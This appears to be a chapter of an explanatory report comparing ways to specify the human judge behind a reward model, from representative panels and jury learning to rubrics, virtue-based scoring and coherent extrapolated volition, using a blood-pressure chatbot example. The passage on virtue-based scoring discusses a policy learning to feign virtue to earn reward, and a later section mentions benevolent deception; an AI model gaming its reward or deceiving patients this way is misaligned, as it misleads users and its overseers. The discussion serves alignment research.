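If a reward model's scores estimate a human judgement, the developer has to specify whose, precisely enough for someone to collect data or write instructions. The developer can ask a sample of a population, predict the verdict of a chosen group, describe one person's values, or write down the standard a judge should apply. More ambitious proposals use the judgement of an ideally virtuous person, or what people would want after long reflection. These judges would not all choose the same answer to the question about blood pressure.

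### Asking a representative panel

The most direct method is to name a population and survey a sample of it. S is then the population, R is picking an answer, and C is the survey, including its instructions, language and time limit. A hospital could draw a random sample of adults with high blood pressure and ask them to choose between the reassuring answer and the blunt one.

Developers rarely recruit this carefully. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset from over 13,000 volunteers, 89.1% of whom identified as male. For the Community Alignment dataset, a labelling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the instructions told them to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric. Half completed 26 conversations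 or fewer, while some completed many more. If every comparison counts equally in training, the busiest raters have the most influence, so a developer who wants a representative dataset has to weight raters as well as recruit them.

A random sample can measure current opinion quite precisely. If 69% of 1,000 randomly chosen patients prefer the reassuring answer, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But the patients in a larger sample would know no more about the threshold for high blood pressure. Sampling also can't determine whether the population should be patients, all adults or the residents of one country, so the developer has to decide.

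Coyne adds that a representative panel probably has authority over a company only if the company agrees to be bound by its results. A company that treats the results as advice learns what patients think without giving them a say.

A finished reward model may represent even a good panel poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model, but the models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others'. The study did not test models trained on representative panels, but its results are a good reason to check a trained model's agreement with each group instead of relying on how the developer recruited the raters.

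### Predicting the verdict of a chosen jury

In jury learning, a network learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment, and the developer picks a jury from these raters. S is this jury, R is each juror's predicted rating, and C is whatever conditions the original raters worked in. *Jury Learning*, the paper that introduced the method, argues that no classifier can satisfy every user, so somebody has to choose whom it should satisfy.

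The makeup of the jury can decide the result. Suppose the network predicts that 69% of patients but only 10% of doctors would pick a reassuring answer over a blunt one. On a jury of nine patients and three doctors, average predicted support for the reassuring answer is 54%. Replacing one patient with a doctor lowers it to 49%, and the blunt answer wins.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares jury learning with a proposed successor, a network that contains several smaller networks and chooses two or three of them for each prediction, depending on the text and on who the rater is. The paper measures the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on five datasets. On the largest, which covers toxic comments, the new method was the most accurate for every demographic group. Jury learning was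 often among the second-best methods but did much worse on that dataset. On a safety dataset, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly, a fine-tuned language model did best.

On one dataset, which contains ratings of how doctors communicate with patients, the new method was the best or statistically tied for best for every group. However, while the texts in the test were new, 87% of the raters overlapped with those in training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method predicts the judgements of people who have never rated anything. If hardly anyone over 80 took part, the predicted ratings of a juror over 80 are mostly guesses. Xu and colleagues also had a language model write ratings in the persona of particular kinds of people, and these matched human ratings moderately well. Such ratings can fill gaps in the data, but if a group is represented only by them, the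 jury includes no judgements from its real members.

Predicting individuals' judgements also assumes that they have stable views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before building a model of each rater.

### Describing a user's values

A developer can also put a description of the user into the model's prompt and ask which answer she would prefer. S is this user, R is her preferring an answer, and C is that the description is true of her. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use such descriptions.

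The researchers took 18 combinations of values from respondents to the World Values Survey. They paired each with 16 combinations of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to create 288 imaginary users. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote two answers that reflected opposite values, such as support for migration and opposition to it, then rewrote them in different styles. Four style variations and six kinds of pair gave 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons. The answers expressed different values in four of the six kinds of pair and differed only in style in the other two.

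The best of six models chose correctly 42% of the time with no description and about 75% of the time with a full description, which contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly when given those statements. The gap still suggests that models have trouble finding the few relevant statements in a full description.

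The models also tended to choose an answer that matched the user's preferred style over one that matched her values. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, they followed style more often by about 33 percentage points on average. This bias remained when the researchers cut the description to four statements of each kind. Suppose a patient's description says that she wants to know about serious risks and likes a warm tone. A model with this bias might give her a reassuring answer, although a blunt one about the risks would fit her values.

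All six models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. More basically, no real user said which answer she preferred. People checked that a sample of the answers expressed the intended values and styles, but the description determined which answer counted as correct. The test therefore measures whether a model can follow a description, not whether the description predicts what someone would choose. A real service would also need to collect 200 statements about a patient's religion, politics and family life, which many patients would reasonably refuse to provide.

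### Giving a language model principles or a rubric

Developers can describe a standard instead of a person. In constitutional AI, people write principles and a language model applies them to answers. Two parties then fill the role of S. According to Coyne, the people who write the principles extend their judgement to new cases, while the language model supplies evidence from its training text of what words such as "harmful" mean. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a body chosen to represent the public selects the principles.

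Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate a standard suited to its social role. Patients, doctors and a hospital might agree that a medical chatbot must never understate a risk to comfort someone. People who want different amounts of comfort could accept this rule, but somebody still has to judge whether calling a blood pressure of 150/95 "only a little above normal" understates the risk.

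A rubric leaves less to interpretation because R is a verdict on each criterion and C includes the exact wording. In *LexRubric* (2026), a language model and three legal experts agreed on an average of 79% of rubric items, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model and human annotators agreed on 89% of 664 items. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, who may have interpreted the rubrics more uniformly than outsiders would.

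In medicine, disagreement among experts limits what any judge can achieve. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which doctors decided whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing lenient doctors with strict ones would change little. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but did not rise when the medical question itself was uncertain. Telling doctors the patient's age and earlier readings might therefore make their verdicts on the blood pressure answers more consistent, though probably only modestly, because missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

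Developers sometimes use a panel of LLM judges and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether fixing the rubric helps. They had five judges from three companies apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and casual chat. A language model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, the researchers had it rewrite the same number of other clauses.

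On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the other clauses produced little of this gain. Agreement between the judges and human experts did not detectably change. On the medical conversations, neither kind of agreement improved. A clearer rubric can evidently lead LLM judges to agree on an interpretation that is no closer to the experts', so a developer can't substitute consensus among LLM judges for asking people.

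### Asking what a virtuous person would do

The judge can also be an imagined person of good character. Supporters of the iVAIS ("ideally virtuous AI systems") proposal want to train a reward model on people's judgements of what an ideally virtuous person would do. S is that imagined person, R is choosing to act in a certain way, and C is the situation the AI system faces. Each answer would get a single "virtuosity" score. They reject separate scores for virtues such as honesty and compassion because they think virtues go wrong in isolation, as when honesty without compassion becomes cruelty. Developers would also tell the policy to be an ideally virtuous agent, and would give lower scores to reasoning aimed at gaining approval or influence.

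One objection is that this score is just another proxy, since a policy could learn to sound virtuous, as it can learn to sound accurate. Supporters accept that this could happen, but reply that the score is meant to guide the policy towards virtue, as praise guides a child, rather than to define virtue. They say language models already have a rough concept of virtue that training can refine. They count a policy that acts honestly only to earn reward as a failure, not a partial success, because it hasn't acquired the intended character. Keeping up the pretence should also be harder than being virtuous, because the policy has to work out both what a virtuous person would do and when it can safely do something else.

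Overoptimisation can happen even if nobody lets the score define virtue, which the supporters are right not to do. Classing pretence as a failure of character doesn't enable a reward model to detect it from the text. The argument that pretending takes extra work applies only to a policy with a hidden aim, because a policy that had just learned what raters mistake for virtue would have nothing extra to work out.

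The supporters cite preliminary studies in which people's intuitions about virtuous character were more stable than their intuitions about what is morally correct. This is evidence about raters, and it doesn't show how a model trained on their judgements would behave. Raters also have to use their own moral views to imagine a virtuous judge, which is the problem Wright raised.

The proposal could still improve the question that raters answer. A rater who would enjoy hearing the reassuring answer might admit that an honest friend wouldn't give it. Researchers could test this by asking half of a panel which answer they prefer and the other half which answer a virtuous person would give, then comparing each half's choices with doctors' verdicts.

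### Predicting what people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI system should initially be guided by what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B. A patient who picks the reassuring answer because she mistakenly believes it is accurate is in a similar position.

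S is humanity, R is wanting something, and C is the list of improvements. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the actual person. The distance is short if she would readily agree once it was explained, and long if she would find the wish incomprehensible. Predicted wishes can also be uncertain or contradict one another. When they are too chaotic, the system should ask its programmers or shut down instead of guessing.

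A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky treated these rules as provisional, because the system's first task would be to find out what procedure people would want it to follow. He included everyone partly to give programmers no more say than anybody else and to give people less reason to fight over the system.

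Nobody has implemented this proposal, which would require detailed predictions of how billions of people would think and influence one another. It would also be hard to test. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he points out that the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages, would have horrified many people from 1800. If the judge were horrified, the cause might therefore be prejudice rather than a mistake in the prediction.

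Critics also question whether idealised judgement is the right standard. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to the assumption that an idealised state reflects human values more truly than the preferences people express now. This objection resembles Enoch's challenge to idealisation. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, notes that idealised people might endorse some benevolent deception, in which case a system that followed their judgement would deceive. For example, well-informed people might approve of a reassuring answer that contains a small falsehood but spares someone a night of worry. The paper would instead require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, whatever people would want.

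A more modest approach is to help people reflect and then ask them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model guides each user through a dialogue about her values, and the results help shape a reward model for her. This approach uses her actual response instead of a prediction, though the language model's questions may influence the values she arrives at.

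Yudkowsky's own rule for everyday help is sensible. A helper shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. A chatbot following this rule could correct a patient's mistake about the threshold, but it couldn't override her informed wish for a gentle tone by appealing to what a braver version of her would want.

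### The blood pressure answers under each judge

The table applies each method to the choice between the reassuring and the blunt answer. The verdicts are guesses based on the figures and examples above.

| Judging subject (S) | Response (R) | Conditions (C) | Probable choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of patients | Picking an answer | They don't know the threshold | Reassuring, by 69% to 31% | Telling them the threshold |
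| A jury of nine patients and three doctors | Predicted choice | Same as for the original raters | Reassuring, narrowly | Replacing one patient with a doctor |
| A patient who wants to know about risks and likes warmth | Preferring an answer | Her description is in the prompt | Reassuring, if the model puts style first | Stating that her values matter more |
| A language model with a rubric | Awarding points | The rubric rewards saying that the reading is high | Blunt | A rubric that gives more points for comfort |
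| An ideally virtuous person, as raters imagine her | Giving an answer | She knows the patient's situation | Blunt | Raters who put compassion before honesty |
| The patient herself after reflection | Wanting an answer | She knows the facts and has thought about them | Blunt | A settled wish for comfort, even at some risk |

Part of the disagreement is about facts. If the patients on the panel switched to the blunt answer after learning the threshold, they would agree with the reflective patient, and the hospital would have good reason to use that answer. But the jury's verdict can change without anyone learning anything, because it depends on how many doctors the jury includes. The hospital would have to justify that number before seeing the result. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the jury until it got the answer it wanted.

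Under coherent extrapolated volition, S would be humanity instead of one patient, and there might be no verdict. People may agree that patients should not die of preventable strokes but disagree on how gently a chatbot should warn them.

### Separate judges for separate questions

The hospital could follow Coyne's recommendation and have doctors rate accuracy and patients rate comfort, instead of choosing one judge. Coyne cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings. He also argues that better methods of pooling mixed ratings can't replace separate ratings, because the problems begin earlier, with whom developers recruit and what they ask.

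Some evidence counts against Coyne's proposal to use separate judges. In *JudgmentBench*, a language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared whole documents recovered the intended order far better than lawyers who scored them against a rubric, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15, and took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons favoured the better document 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. This result is a better argument against long checklists than against separate judges, because the rubrics divided quality into many small criteria, while Coyne's proposal needs only a few broad dimensions. A doctor could still compare two whole answers for accuracy.

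The harder problem is how to combine the dimensions. Suppose that doctors and patients give these scores out of ten, including scores for the answer that gently recommends an appointment soon:

| Answer | Accuracy (doctors) | Comfort (patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 4 | 9 |
| Blunt | 9 | 3 |
| Gentle | 9 | 7 |

If accuracy has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the blunt answer beats the reassuring one when

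9w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w)

which means that w must be above 6/11, or about 55%. The weight decides the result, but Coyne points out that a single overall rating also contains a weighting, only a hidden one.

Separate scores also show how much the weights can change before another answer wins. The gentle answer is as accurate as the blunt one and more comforting, so it is better whenever comfort has any weight. It also beats the reassuring answer whenever accuracy gets more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the weight. People who disagree sharply about how to weigh accuracy and comfort could therefore accept the same answer. An overall rating might also put the gentle answer first, but it wouldn't show this range of weights.

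However, adding the scores gives the reassuring answer full credit for its comfort, even though some of that comfort comes from a false impression. It would be better if doctors first excluded any answer with a medically important error and patients then chose among the rest. Doctors would have to say whether each answer is acceptable, not just which is better. They would sometimes disagree, as they do in HealthBench, so the hospital would also need a rule for split verdicts.

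This order suits questions where a mistake could harm someone's health, but choosing it is a judgement about what matters most. The hospital also has to decide how large an error must be before no amount of comfort can excuse it. Doctors can estimate how many strokes a given delay would cause, but their training doesn't give them special authority on how much risk is worth accepting for peace of mind. An informed panel of patients would be a better judge of that.
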